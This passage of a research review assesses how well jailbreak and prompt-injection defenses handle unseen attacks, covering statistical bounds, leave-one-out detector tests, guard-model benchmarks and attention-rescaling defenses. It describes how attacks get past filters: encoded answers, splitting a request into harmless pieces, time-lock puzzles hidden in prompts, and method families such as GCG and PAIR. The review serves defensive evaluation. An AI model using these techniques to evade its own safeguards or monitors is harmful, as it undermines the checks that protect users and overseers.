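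An estimate from a single collection can still be far from the truth. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at about 0.61/N. That means a typical error of about 8 percentage points for 100 attacks, which is larger than the 6% estimate itself, and about 0.8 points for 10,000 attacks.

The estimate also depends on the taxonomy. If the tester decides two of the six lone attacks are the same trick, n₁ falls from six to four and the estimate from 6% to 4%. New families therefore tend to look rarer when the taxonomy has catch-all categories and more common when its names are inconsistent.

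Even an accurate estimate describes only the average attack. Suppose a defense stops 99% of attacks from known families and none from new ones. If 6% of attacks come from new families, the average success rate is 0.94 × 1% + 0.06 × 100%, or about 7%. That may be acceptable if most attackers copy old prompts. But an attacker who has found a new family can use it for every attempt, and all of those attempts will succeed.

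*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) expresses the difference as a lower bound on the expected loss per use. The bound is the chance that the user is an adversary, times the chance that the adversary succeeds, times the smallest loss that a success can cause. If the library's chatbot has a million conversations a month, and one in 100,000 is with an attacker who always succeeds, it reveals ten endings a month. A detector that missed only these ten attacks would have an error rate of 0.001%. The library could probably tolerate this, but ten successful attacks on a model with dangerous knowledge could be a disaster.

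### How little a few held-out families prove

A developer can also test a defense on attack families that weren't used to build it. If a share p of all new families would get through, the chance that the defense blocks all n families drawn at random is (1 − p)ⁿ. When it does block all n, setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on p, 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Random new families tested, all blocked | Upper bound on the share that would get through |
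|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 17 | 16% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

So even if a defense stops all ten families it is tested on, up to 26% of new families could still get through. The system-prompt detector from the first section caught nearly every attack from four held-out methods. Even if we count those methods as four randomly drawn families, the upper bound is 53%. A perfect result on 17 new families, one for each leaf in the MLCommons tree, would still leave an upper bound of 16%.

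Adding prompts from the same families doesn't solve this problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same formula to prompts and finds that 299 clean results are needed to support a failure rate below 1%. Kaur, who works for the security company APIsec, stresses that the trials must be roughly independent. A clean result on AdvBench's 520 prompts would give an upper bound of about 0.6% on the failure rate for similar prompts. But if the tester disguised all 520 with the same trick, the test would cover only one family, and the upper bound for new families would be 95%.

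The results can also help distinguish a weak defense from a strong one. Suppose 10% of new families get through a weak defense and 5% get through a strong one. Ten clean results multiply the odds that the defense is weak by (0.90/0.95)¹⁰, or 0.58. If the odds were even at first, the chance that the defense is weak falls only from 50% to 37%. Reducing the odds tenfold would take 43 clean results.

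A few difficult attack families could provide more evidence of robustness than dozens of easy ones, provided the tester knows how well they separate strong defenses from weak ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a test campaign has a 90% chance of breaking an unsafe system and a 10% chance of breaking a safe one. Surviving one campaign therefore multiplies the odds that a system is safe by nine. If the campaign has a 90% chance of breaking either system, surviving it is no evidence of safety. Testers can learn how well an attack separates defenses only from systems whose strength they already know, and a new attack may not separate future systems in the same way.

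### When attackers respond to the defense

These calculations assume that future attacks come from the same source as the ones in the collection. Testers can't sample at random from attack families that nobody has invented yet. They usually take their held-out families from published papers, which the defense's developers may also have read.

A defense also changes which attacks people use. If the library blocks role-play, readers who relied on it may give up or switch to another attack. The 6% estimate came from the mix of attacks before the block, so it doesn't apply to the new mix.

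Copying creates a different problem because it can lower the estimate without reducing the number of undiscovered families. Suppose one of the tester's 100 attacks becomes popular on a forum and 200 copies arrive. If six attacks are still alone in their families, the estimate falls from 6/100 to 6/300, or 2%. The lower estimate may correctly reflect a high chance that the next attack will be a copy, but there are still as many families left to discover.

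Software testing has a milder version of this problem. Fuzzers are programs that look for faults in other programs by feeding them large numbers of inputs, and some choose new inputs based on earlier results. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for new species, finds that this feedback biases its estimates of how much remains undiscovered, though the bias shrinks as discoveries slow down. With jailbreaks, the defense can change as well as the search, so there is less reason to expect the bias to shrink.

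A developer can make the assumption more realistic by controlling the source of the attacks, such as by running an automated attack generator with fixed settings. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) shows how to use Good–Turing when a test campaign has found no errors. An error would be something new, so the estimated chance that the next input reveals anything new is an upper bound on the chance that it exposes an error.

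Two recent papers extend the method to AI. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a bound that remains valid when testers check the results before deciding whether to continue. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) counts situations for which a system has too few examples, as well as those for which it has none. A similar count for jailbreaks would include families that appear in the training data only once or twice. But a bound for an automated generator doesn't cover attacks that a person could think of and the generator would never produce.

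Rare events are hard to estimate even without an adversary. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no method can reliably estimate the missing mass (the total probability of types not yet seen) to within a small relative error without some assumption about the distribution. If the estimate is 0.1% and the true value is 1%, the error is only 0.9 percentage points, but the estimate is ten times too low. A developer worried about a single catastrophic attack succeeding needs a small relative error, not just a small absolute one.

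### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Several papers prove that certain defenses can't stop every attack. The proofs mainly concern the best possible attack rather than the average one, and they can show whether, and under what assumptions, a developer could ever guarantee that no attack will succeed. None compares a defense trained on many attack families with one trained on few, so they can't show whether wider coverage helps.

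Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Before any prompt, the bad part has a small weight α. Each sentence typical of the bad part makes the model more likely to continue in that style, much as each clue can strengthen a detective's suspicion. They prove that some prompt can bring the model's average behavior within ε of the bad part's guaranteed level of badness. The required length, in sentences, is:

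(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

β measures how easy it is to tell the two parts apart. If β is 10, α is one in a billion and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. Safety training that makes α a thousand times smaller adds only ln(1000)/10, or about 0.7 sentences. A fixed safety instruction at the start of the conversation lengthens the required prompt roughly in proportion to the instruction's own length.

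Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B, a small model from 2023. They trained a copy to be disagreeable and prompted the original with the copy's sentences. The original stopped being agreeable after roughly the three sentences that the theory predicted. The copy was a stand-in for the bad part of the model, which nobody knows how to extract. Becoming disagreeable is also quite different from giving accurate instructions for a weapon.

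The proof assumes that the bad part stays bad whatever the prompt and remains distinguishable from the good part. It also assumes that prompts can be as long as the formula requires and that nobody adjusts the model's parameters or activations during use. It doesn't cover a separate detector, which might easily flag several sentences of bad behavior in a prompt. So the theorem is a reason to doubt that safety training alone can be perfect, but it doesn't show that every complete system has a practical jailbreak.

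In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider filters that judge the meaning of a model's output. Their first argument uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program whether its behavior is allowed. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory.

Their second argument applies to outputs of limited length. It assumes that a model can apply any reversible code the user requests, and that a coded message is forbidden whenever its plain version is forbidden and the user can decode it. Suppose the library's chatbot answers, "The heron is by the door." The sentence looks harmless, but in the reader's private code it may mean that the gardener did it. Any allowed sentence could stand for any forbidden one, so a filter without access to the code must allow everything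 or forbid everything.

This requires a very capable model and a filter that can't identify which code is in use. A filter that reads the whole conversation might detect the reader's explanation of the code. Attackers also usually can't choose a code that turns an answer they don't yet know into a natural sentence. They would probably use ordinary encryption, which looks like gibberish, and the library could block that with little downside.

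The third argument is that a request can be split into harmless pieces. A reader could ask in separate conversations whether the butler, the doctor and the niece each have a sound alibi, and then work out that the gardener is guilty. Judging each answer separately wouldn't reveal the attack. The reader does have to know how to combine the answers. Glukhov and colleagues suggest monitoring users and controlling access as possible defenses.

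In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a result about filters that are much faster than the model they protect. They use time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long, predictable time to solve, even with many processors. In the version they choose, the solver must square a number t times in a row and keep the remainder after dividing by n. Someone who knows the two prime factors of n can skip most of the work.

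In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request using the puzzle's answer as the key, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the seemingly random word choices of an innocent prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but the filter doesn't, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist and that the model was built to look for them. Ball and colleagues admit that such a model is contrived, but point out that a flaw in Ethereum contracts also seemed theoretical until attackers used it to steal over $60 million in 2016.

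They conclude that filtering inputs without access to a model's internals is impossible in principle, but they prove only that some models have no adequate fast filter. A separate theorem covers output filters, including ones slower than the model, but it needs a specially constructed model and definition of harm. The practical risk is probably simpler. If a detector is much less capable than the model it protects, an attacker may find a code that only the model can read.

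*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) reaches a related result for defenses wrapped around a model. Under its assumptions, some prompts remain exactly at the boundary between safe and unsafe. The paper acknowledges that this is harmless if behavior at the boundary is benign. A persistent unsafe region appears only if the level of risk also changes steeply enough from one prompt to the next.

Amer and colleagues explain most clearly what results of this kind leave open. If a model can produce any string of text, a perfect filter, which blocks every forbidden output and allows every permitted one, exists only if an algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. Otherwise, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, though they could still be extremely rare in use. For any fixed distribution of outputs and any error rate above zero, some filter blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted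 outputs at a lower rate. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect filter also exists in principle because there are finitely many forbidden outputs, but finding it may be impractical.

Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that rules about meaning or effects specify a tolerated error rate, a pattern of use and an adversary. A monitor can perfectly enforce some rules about actions if it can see each action and stop it. For example, if the library's chatbot could look up borrowing records, a monitor could block every lookup, even when the request came from a new family of attack. Keeping the murderer's name secret is harder, because the chatbot can reveal it in any wording the reader understands.

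## Detectors tested on attacks and datasets left out of training

Nobody can test a detector on attacks that don't exist yet, but researchers can hide some known attacks during training and use them as a substitute. The usual procedure is leave-one-out testing:

1. Sort the attacks into groups, such as families, methods or source datasets.
2. Set one group aside.
3. Train the detector and choose its settings using only the other groups.
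4. Test it on the group that was set aside.
5. Repeat with every group in turn, training a new detector each time, and average the results.

Many published scores come from a random split instead. If the library has 100 attacks from each of five families, a random 80/20 split trains the detector on about 80 attacks from each family and tests it on the remaining 20 or so, so the test only covers new prompts from known methods. Leave-one-out testing trains the detector on the 400 attacks from four families and tests it on the 100 from the fifth. The gap between the two scores estimates how much the detector relies on having trained on that family.

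### Holding out one method

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. They sent the resulting prompts and the 300 plain requests, 10,800 prompts in total, to five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. An automated judge labeled which attempts succeeded. They trained probes to predict whether each attempt would succeed, using only the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it began its answer.

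Half of the attempts in the random-split test succeeded, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For the second test, Kirch and colleagues took the ten most successful methods against each model and held out one at a time. The ranges below cover three types of probe.

| Model | Accuracy on known methods | Mean accuracy on held-out methods |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 70–77% | 47–61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86–88% | 55–62% |
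| Llama 3.2 3B | 81–83% | 55–64% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79–81% | 41–51% |
| Ministral 8B | 87–89% | 74–79% |

The held-out averages may be slightly too high, because they seem to include one result with nothing held out. Comparing them with a 50% baseline also makes them look better than they should, because each held-out test used all 300 prompts for a method, and successes and failures were no longer balanced. Against Llama 3.2 3B, the best method succeeded only 14% of the time, so a probe that always predicted failure would have been right at least 86% of the time on every held-out method, far more often than the real probes were.

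The same imbalance may help explain why Ministral was an exception. Kirch and colleagues note that this model had no explicit safety fine-tuning, and one method succeeded against it more than 90% of the time. A probe that tended to predict success could score well on such a method even if it had not learned what makes the method work.

Holding out one method is also an easier test than holding out a whole family. For example, the ten methods used against Gemma included two versions of prefix injection, so the probe could be trained on one version and tested on the other. This advantage makes the low scores more striking.

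However, the probes predicted whether an attack would succeed, which is a different task from detecting one. All 10,800 prompts contained harmful requests, so the probes never had to distinguish a jailbreak from an ordinary question. The library would want its detector to flag the copy-editor message even if the chatbot was going to refuse it. Attacks might succeed for different reasons and still be easy to recognize as attacks. Kirch and colleagues take their results as evidence that jailbreaks don't all share one simple mechanism, but they accept that other kinds of probe might find one.

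### Holding out a whole dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, trained probes to distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones. The data came from 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a password. Fomin compared two tests. The first was ordinary cross-validation, which splits the combined data randomly into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The second left one entire dataset out of training at a time and tested on that dataset.

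The main measure was AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUC was 0.996 with cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets left out, so the chance of ranking a pair of prompts wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models, AUC was between 0.080 and 0.165 higher with cross-validation than with whole datasets left out. Some of this gap may have come from combining the scores of separately trained probes, which might not use the same scale.

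Detection rates varied greatly between datasets and models. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent without training on that dataset, while probes on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none. On Llama, the detection rate was 90.8% for AdvBench but 42.8% for HarmBench, although both consist mainly of plain harmful requests. A held-out dataset may contain a family of attacks that the detector has already trained on, and a change in subject, wording or format can still lower its score.

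Fomin also left out whole categories of attack. Leaving both AdvBench and HarmBench out of training lowered average detection on them from 71.1% to 44.6%. Leaving out two jailbreak datasets barely changed average detection on those, from 70.8% to 69.8%. But the probes could still learn about jailbreaks from other datasets in the collection, which mixed them with other prompts, so this result doesn't show that the probes could handle an unfamiliar category.

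### Learning the dataset instead of the attack

One possible reason for the gap is shortcut learning, where a classifier relies on a pattern that gives the right answer in its training data for the wrong reason. Suppose all the library's attack examples came from a forum and began with a username, while all its harmless examples came from a catalog search form. A detector could get a perfect score on these examples by looking for usernames, then miss an attack typed into the search form.

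Fomin's collection made such shortcuts easy to learn, because six datasets were entirely malicious and five were entirely harmless. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy using features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into parts that are easier to interpret. Accuracy was 89.1% with raw activations.

To find possible shortcuts, Fomin removed each dataset in turn and measured how much of each feature's weight in the classifier remained. A feature's retention is the lowest value of w₍₋ᵢ₎/w across all datasets, where w is its weight with all the data and w₍₋ᵢ₎ is its weight without dataset i. For example, a feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.1 when one dataset is removed has a retention of at most 5%. Fomin counted features with a retention of 50% or less as shortcuts. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14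 were shortcuts on Llama and 22 were on Gemma 3 27B. The share of shortcuts ranged from 14% to 56% when Fomin varied the cutoff from 30% to 70%.

Removing the 14 shortcut features from the Llama classifier changed its AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for their loss. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these features caused the gap. Seven standard fixes failed to close the gap, including training the classifier to ignore which dataset a prompt came from and giving more weight to prompts from small datasets. The fixes changed average accuracy by between -1.75 and +0.7 points. Fomin tried only a limited range of settings, so better tuning might help somewhat.

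The least successful fix removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the source dataset. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one dataset of malicious emails but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing random directions instead had almost no effect. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to help identify attacks too, which makes it hard to remove without hurting detection.

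Shortcuts can also affect a leave-one-family-out test if the harmless prompts in training and testing come from the same pool. The system-prompt detector from the first section had near-perfect results on held-out methods, but *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* reports that its harmless prompts were shared in this way. A detector that learned to recognize the pool and flag everything else would get a perfect score on this test, but would flag many harmless prompts from real users. There is no evidence that this detector did so, but the test couldn't rule it out.

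*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes a stricter design, which tests detectors on attacks and harmless prompts from new sources that were kept out of both training and threshold tuning. One test set includes harmless prompts with attack-like wording, which would expose a detector that simply flags suspicious words.

### A high AUC can hide a useless detector

A good AUC on unfamiliar attacks doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch them. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors, all of which use a model's internal signals, on twelve groups of published jailbreaks. One detector, MTK, comes from *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026). Its developers gave it ordinary harmless prompts and plain harmful requests but no jailbreaks, so all twelve groups were new to it.

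MTK's average AUC on four small models was between 0.912 and 0.962. When Tehabsim and colleagues set its threshold to flag about 5% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users, it caught between 55% and 74% of attacks on average. When the limit was about 1%, it caught between 12.5% and 37%, and none of the four detectors caught more than 41.6% on average.

In the most extreme case, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 on an attack called SAA against Llama 3 8B but caught only 0.2% of the attack prompts when limited to flagging 5% of harmless prompts. If every attack scored higher than 92% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 8%, for example, the AUC would be 0.92, but a threshold that flagged only 5% of harmless prompts would be above every attack's score and catch none of them. Against Llama 2 7B, a small change in the threshold raised the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% and detection of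 SAA from 11.4% to 100%.

The threshold also depends on which harmless prompts the developer uses to set it. Tehabsim and colleagues used a curated set of instructions to set a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, but MTK then flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of real users' harmless prompts. A detector can therefore seem to handle new attacks well because its threshold is too low for ordinary use.

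Tehabsim and colleagues also tested whether covering one attack helps against others. MTK scores a prompt by comparing it with 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious. The researchers replaced 200 of the malicious ones with SAA-style prompts, then reset the threshold. The table shows detection at the 5% limit.

| Model | SAA, before and after | Average of the other eleven, before and after |
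|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.0% → 70.6% | 61.0% → 56.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% → 100% | 78.5% → 72.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.8% → 32.4% | 47.2% → 9.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 1.1% → 100% | 56.3% → 49.2% |

Covering SAA greatly improved detection of SAA on three models, but average detection of the other attacks fell on all four. Replacing 200 reference prompts could itself have caused some of that drop. When the researchers substituted ordinary malicious prompts, average detection of the other attacks on Llama 2 fell to 55.5%, almost the same as with the SAA prompts. The drops on the other three models were larger than in this control. The test covers only one detector and one added attack, but it is direct evidence that wider coverage doesn't always help against attacks that are still not covered.

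### Guard models and newly written prompts

A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Its developers' *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives it an average F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, of 90.0 on English prompt benchmarks.

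Young's accuracy figures partly reflect how many harmless prompts each set contained. The public set had 500 among its 1,300 prompts, but the new set had only 10 among 145. A guard that never flagged anything would be 38% accurate on the public set and 7% accurate on the new one. The share of harmful prompts that each guard caught is a more useful measure. The ranges below allow for any result on the ten harmless new prompts.

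| Guard | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught | Harmless prompts misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 90–91% | 29–36% | 8.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 84–85% | 37–44% | 8.2% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 82–83% | 43–50% | 12.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 49–51% | 46–53% | 34.3% |

Qwen3Guard's drop was therefore real, and the four guards' ranking on new prompts seems roughly the reverse of their ranking on public ones. Young concludes that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B generalized best, because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. But it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and misclassified a third of the harmless ones. In 11.1% of cases, it answered the prompt instead of classifying it. The larger Granite model is probably the better choice, since it caught nearly as many new attacks with far fewer errors on harmless prompts.

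Most of the new prompts presented requests as business or research, so they were closer to new prompts in known families than to new families. Young wrote them to be difficult, and some may not be harmful. One is a question about which security measures protect against social engineering, and a guard that let it through would be counted as failing. The study also can't show whether the developers had trained their guards on the public prompts or whether the new prompts were just harder.

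Sometimes a detector fails a test because it wasn't built to detect what the test contains. ProtectAI built its v2 detector to find prompt injections. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that this detector had an F1 score of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data, but 0.000 on 200 JailbreakBench prompts, which are plain requests, half of them harmful. *GuardNet* treats this as a complete failure to generalize, although the detector wasn't built for such requests. In Fomin's tests, it also caught 0% of plain harmful requests, but it caught 73.6% of jailbreaks while flagging 4.2% of harmless prompts. Deepset's detector caught 96.6% of the same jailbreaks, but this high rate was of little use because the detector also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

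### Familiar attacks in unfamiliar text

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found some detectors that generalized much better. Liu tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors on three benchmarks, setting each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless text. Two benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, contain the kind of text that tools return to an AI agent, such as calendar entries and product records. The third, BIPIA, hides instructions in emails, tables and answers about code.

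| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard's published training data includes 1,116 examples from BIPIA. Liu's BIPIA test used different attacks, but they came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of text. The Horizon-Labs detector did best on both agent benchmarks, and none of the benchmarks' attacks turned up in the training datasets Liu checked. The detector's developers had trained it on other instructions hidden in documents and tool results. At its normal threshold, it flagged none of the harmless AgentDojo outputs and only 0.7% of those from τ-bench.

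Liu argues that detectors do better the more closely a test matches the form of their training data. In the library example, a detector might recognize a malicious instruction in a reader's message but miss the same instruction inside a book review. One comparison supports this. PIGuard had trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions used in the τ-bench test, but only as short prompts. When the instructions appeared inside product records, it caught 52.1% of outputs with instructions it had seen and 55.8% of those with instructions it hadn't. With only nine unseen instructions, the small difference means little, but there was no sign that training on the other 53 had helped.

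This suggests that training on many attacks may not be enough if they all appear in the same kind of text. It also explains why Horizon-Labs could generalize well to unfamiliar instructions in tool results while missing most of the attacks in BIPIA.

The rankings were not very useful for choosing a detector because they changed so much between benchmarks. Liu compared them using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. It was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. With only fifteen detectors, there could still be a moderate relationship between the agent benchmarks. Their rankings by false-positive rate were more similar, with a τ of 0.67. A library could therefore learn more from one of these tests about false alarms than about which detector would catch the most attacks elsewhere.

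### Testing on attacks from later months

Researchers can also split attacks by date, which is closer to what a developer faces after releasing a detector. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dating from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

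Retraining helped even without new human labels. Each week, the detector labelled the latest prompts itself, and the researchers used those labels to train the next version. With false positives limited to 0.1%, the retrained detector missed about 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 4.2% for the unchanged detector. Retraining on human labels gave almost the same result.

These results are much better than those in most of the leave-one-out tests, but the jailbreaks also changed slowly. They were all single messages written by people and designed to work with many harmful requests. Most came from a website where users voted for their favorites. The researchers used the votes to simulate which jailbreaks people would try each day, so a popular one could appear many times. If a very different attack appeared, the detector might label it harmless and then train on that wrong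 label.

Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system that tests what a suspected jailbreak does instead of how it is written. When a model gives a harmful response, the system replaces the harmful request in the prompt with each of ten others and checks whether the rest of the prompt gets harmful answers to those too. It missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 1%, so it was less accurate than the retrained detector on familiar attacks. But it was better at finding machine-optimized attacks, including GCG, which were not in the training data. However, it can identify a new jailbreak only after a model has produced a harmful response.

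## Defenses trained on some attack families and tested on others

Researchers can run the same kind of test on defenses that change a model's parameters or activations, by training on some attack families and measuring success on the rest. *AttentionSwitch* (November 2026) contains the most direct comparison. Its defense rejected almost the same share of attacks after training only on plain harmful requests as after training on three attack families.

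### One family compared with three

The defense multiplies the output of each selected attention head by a number α, which it calculates for every token in the prompt:

α = exp(ln 5 × tanh(q·w/√d + b))

Here q is the head's query vector (rescaled to a standard size), which determines what earlier text the head draws on, and d is the number of entries in q. The researchers train w and b and keep the model's own parameters fixed. Since tanh is between −1 and 1, α is between 1/5 and 5. Training can therefore weaken heads that contribute to harmful answers and strengthen heads that contribute to refusals, in each case by up to a factor of five.

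The training examples pair harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with the model's usual answers. The researchers train the multipliers for all heads, use training to select the most useful 20%, and then tune only those. Every run in the table below used 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples. The three-family version had five plain requests, five jailbreaks written by people and five GCG prompts, so wider coverage meant fewer examples of each type.

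The test used nine types of harmful prompt, 235 of each, on five models. One type was PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting a request until the target answers it. The table shows the average percentage of prompts refused. In the last two rows, lower is better.

| Test prompts | No defense | Trained on plain requests | Trained on human-written jailbreaks | Trained on GCG | Trained on all three |
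|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 90.4 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 99.7 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 57.2 | 94.4 | 98.9 | 93.7 | 88.7 |
| GCG | 69.5 | 95.6 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 97.6 |
| Five other optimization attacks | 75.0 | 97.0 | 98.0 | 98.3 | 98.2 |
| PAIR | 48.9 | 93.8 | 98.5 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| Average of all nine types | 71.2 | 96.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 | 96.6 |
| Ordinary requests | 0.9 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
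| Harmless requests that sound alarming (XSTest) | 8.6 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.4 | 10.1 |

The three-family version did worse on human-written jailbreaks than the version trained on plain requests, even though its training set included five human-written jailbreaks. Almost all of the difference came from two of the models, DeepSeek and OpenChat. With so few examples, the particular jailbreaks in the training set may matter more than the number of families. A larger three-family version, trained on 60 harmful and 60 harmless examples, rejected 99.05% of attacks, but its refusal rate on XSTest rose to 13.04%. There were no single-family runs of that size, so we can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of more data.

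The version trained on human-written jailbreaks had the best average and the best result on PAIR, but it also refused twice as many harmless requests as the version trained on plain requests. Part of its advantage may therefore come from refusing more requests of any kind. A fairer comparison would adjust the versions to refuse the same share of harmless requests, as Liu did with prompt-injection detectors.

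The choice of method mattered much more than the choice of families. Changing the training family moved AttentionSwitch's average by less than two points. ASGuard, an earlier defense that also rescales attention heads, rejected only 79.5% of attacks after training on the same 30 examples from three families. Ordinary fine-tuning on those examples rejected 96.1% of attacks, but the fine-tuned models gave helpful answers to just 24.6% of ordinary requests.

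### Teaching a model the parts of an attack

In *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to use known attacks to defend against new ones by breaking attacks into smaller parts. They analyzed 13 jailbreak techniques and identified 21 basic manipulations, such as replacing words or translating text, which they call meta-operations. If new attacks mostly recombine old manipulations, a model that recognizes the manipulations could recognize the attacks too.

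Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to write out its reasoning before it answers. It considers the prompt as a whole, checks any suspicious parts for the listed manipulations, identifies the real request and then responds. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several responses and is trained to favor those with higher scores. A response scores points for being correct and for sound reasoning, and gets a bonus for identifying a manipulation that isn't on the list. To encourage exploration, the bonus grows with the model's uncertainty about the words it uses to name the manipulation, up to a cap.

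Pu and colleagues then tested three attacks that the list could largely account for and four newer ones it didn't cover. The table shows attack success rates averaged across three models and two sets of harmful requests.

| Attacks | No defense | With the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Three listed attacks | 56.4% | 0.2% |
| Four unlisted attacks | 80.3% | 3.1% |

The unlisted attacks usually worked on the undefended models, so they were not weak. They may have been harder to stop for reasons unrelated to the list. Paraphrasing, a defense that rewords each prompt and involves no training on attacks, also let through more of the unlisted attacks (60%) than the listed ones (38%) on one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, with requests from JailbreakBench. Some of the remaining gap in the table is therefore probably due to the difficulty of the attacks rather than their novelty.

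Results for the same model show how much each stage of training contributed. Without any defense, the four unlisted attacks succeeded 91.7% of the time on average. The first stage, training on the list, accounted for most of the improvement, lowering the rate to 24.6%. Adding standard reinforcement learning lowered it to 14.9%, and using the version with the bonus instead lowered it to 4.2%. (The 4.2% comes from the main results for Qwen, because the last row of the published comparison repeats the results for Llama.)

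Over-refusal on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, fell from 15.1% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 11.9% to 6.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. The low attack success rates therefore don't come from the models refusing anything that looks suspicious.

In another experiment, Pu and colleagues took the training manipulations from only two or three of five attack methods and tested the model on the rest. Manipulations from ReNeLLM and CodeAttack transferred well, while those from PAIR and FlipAttack transferred less well. The researchers suggest that ReNeLLM and CodeAttack transfer well because they place a request inside a larger scenario or structure, similar to how one of the other attacks uses function calls. If so, transfer depends on an underlying similarity between attacks, and the "unseen" attacks may be closer to new methods in known families than to new families.

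But a simpler explanation is that the two versions were tested on different attacks. After training on ReNeLLM and CodeAttack, the remaining attacks included PAIR, which succeeded only 29.8% of the time against undefended Qwen2.5-7B. After training on PAIR and FlipAttack, all three remaining attacks had undefended success rates of at least 78%. The undefended success rate averaged about 71% for the first group and 87% for the second, so the second test was harder regardless of what the model had learned. Comparing both versions on FunctionAttack, the one attack neither had trained on, would remove this problem.

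### Defenses with no jailbreaks in training

If plain harmful requests are enough, a developer may not need a list of jailbreaks. *Steering Beyond the Support*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, replaces the list with simulated attacks on the model's activations. The method takes the activations produced when the model refuses a plain harmful request and pushes them in various directions to imitate those of a jailbroken model. It then trains a correction that pushes the simulated activations back toward refusal and leaves those for harmless prompts alone. The two steps alternate, so the correction keeps training against new simulated attacks.

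Attack success rates were mostly below 5% for six established families of jailbreaks on three models. As training went on, the simulated activations covered more of the region that real jailbreaks occupy. The defense therefore still relies on a kind of coverage, but of internal states instead of written prompts. This could be an advantage, since many different prompts might lead to similar states. The defense would fail against an attack that leads to a state the simulation never reaches. We can't estimate how common such attacks are from tests on six well-known families.

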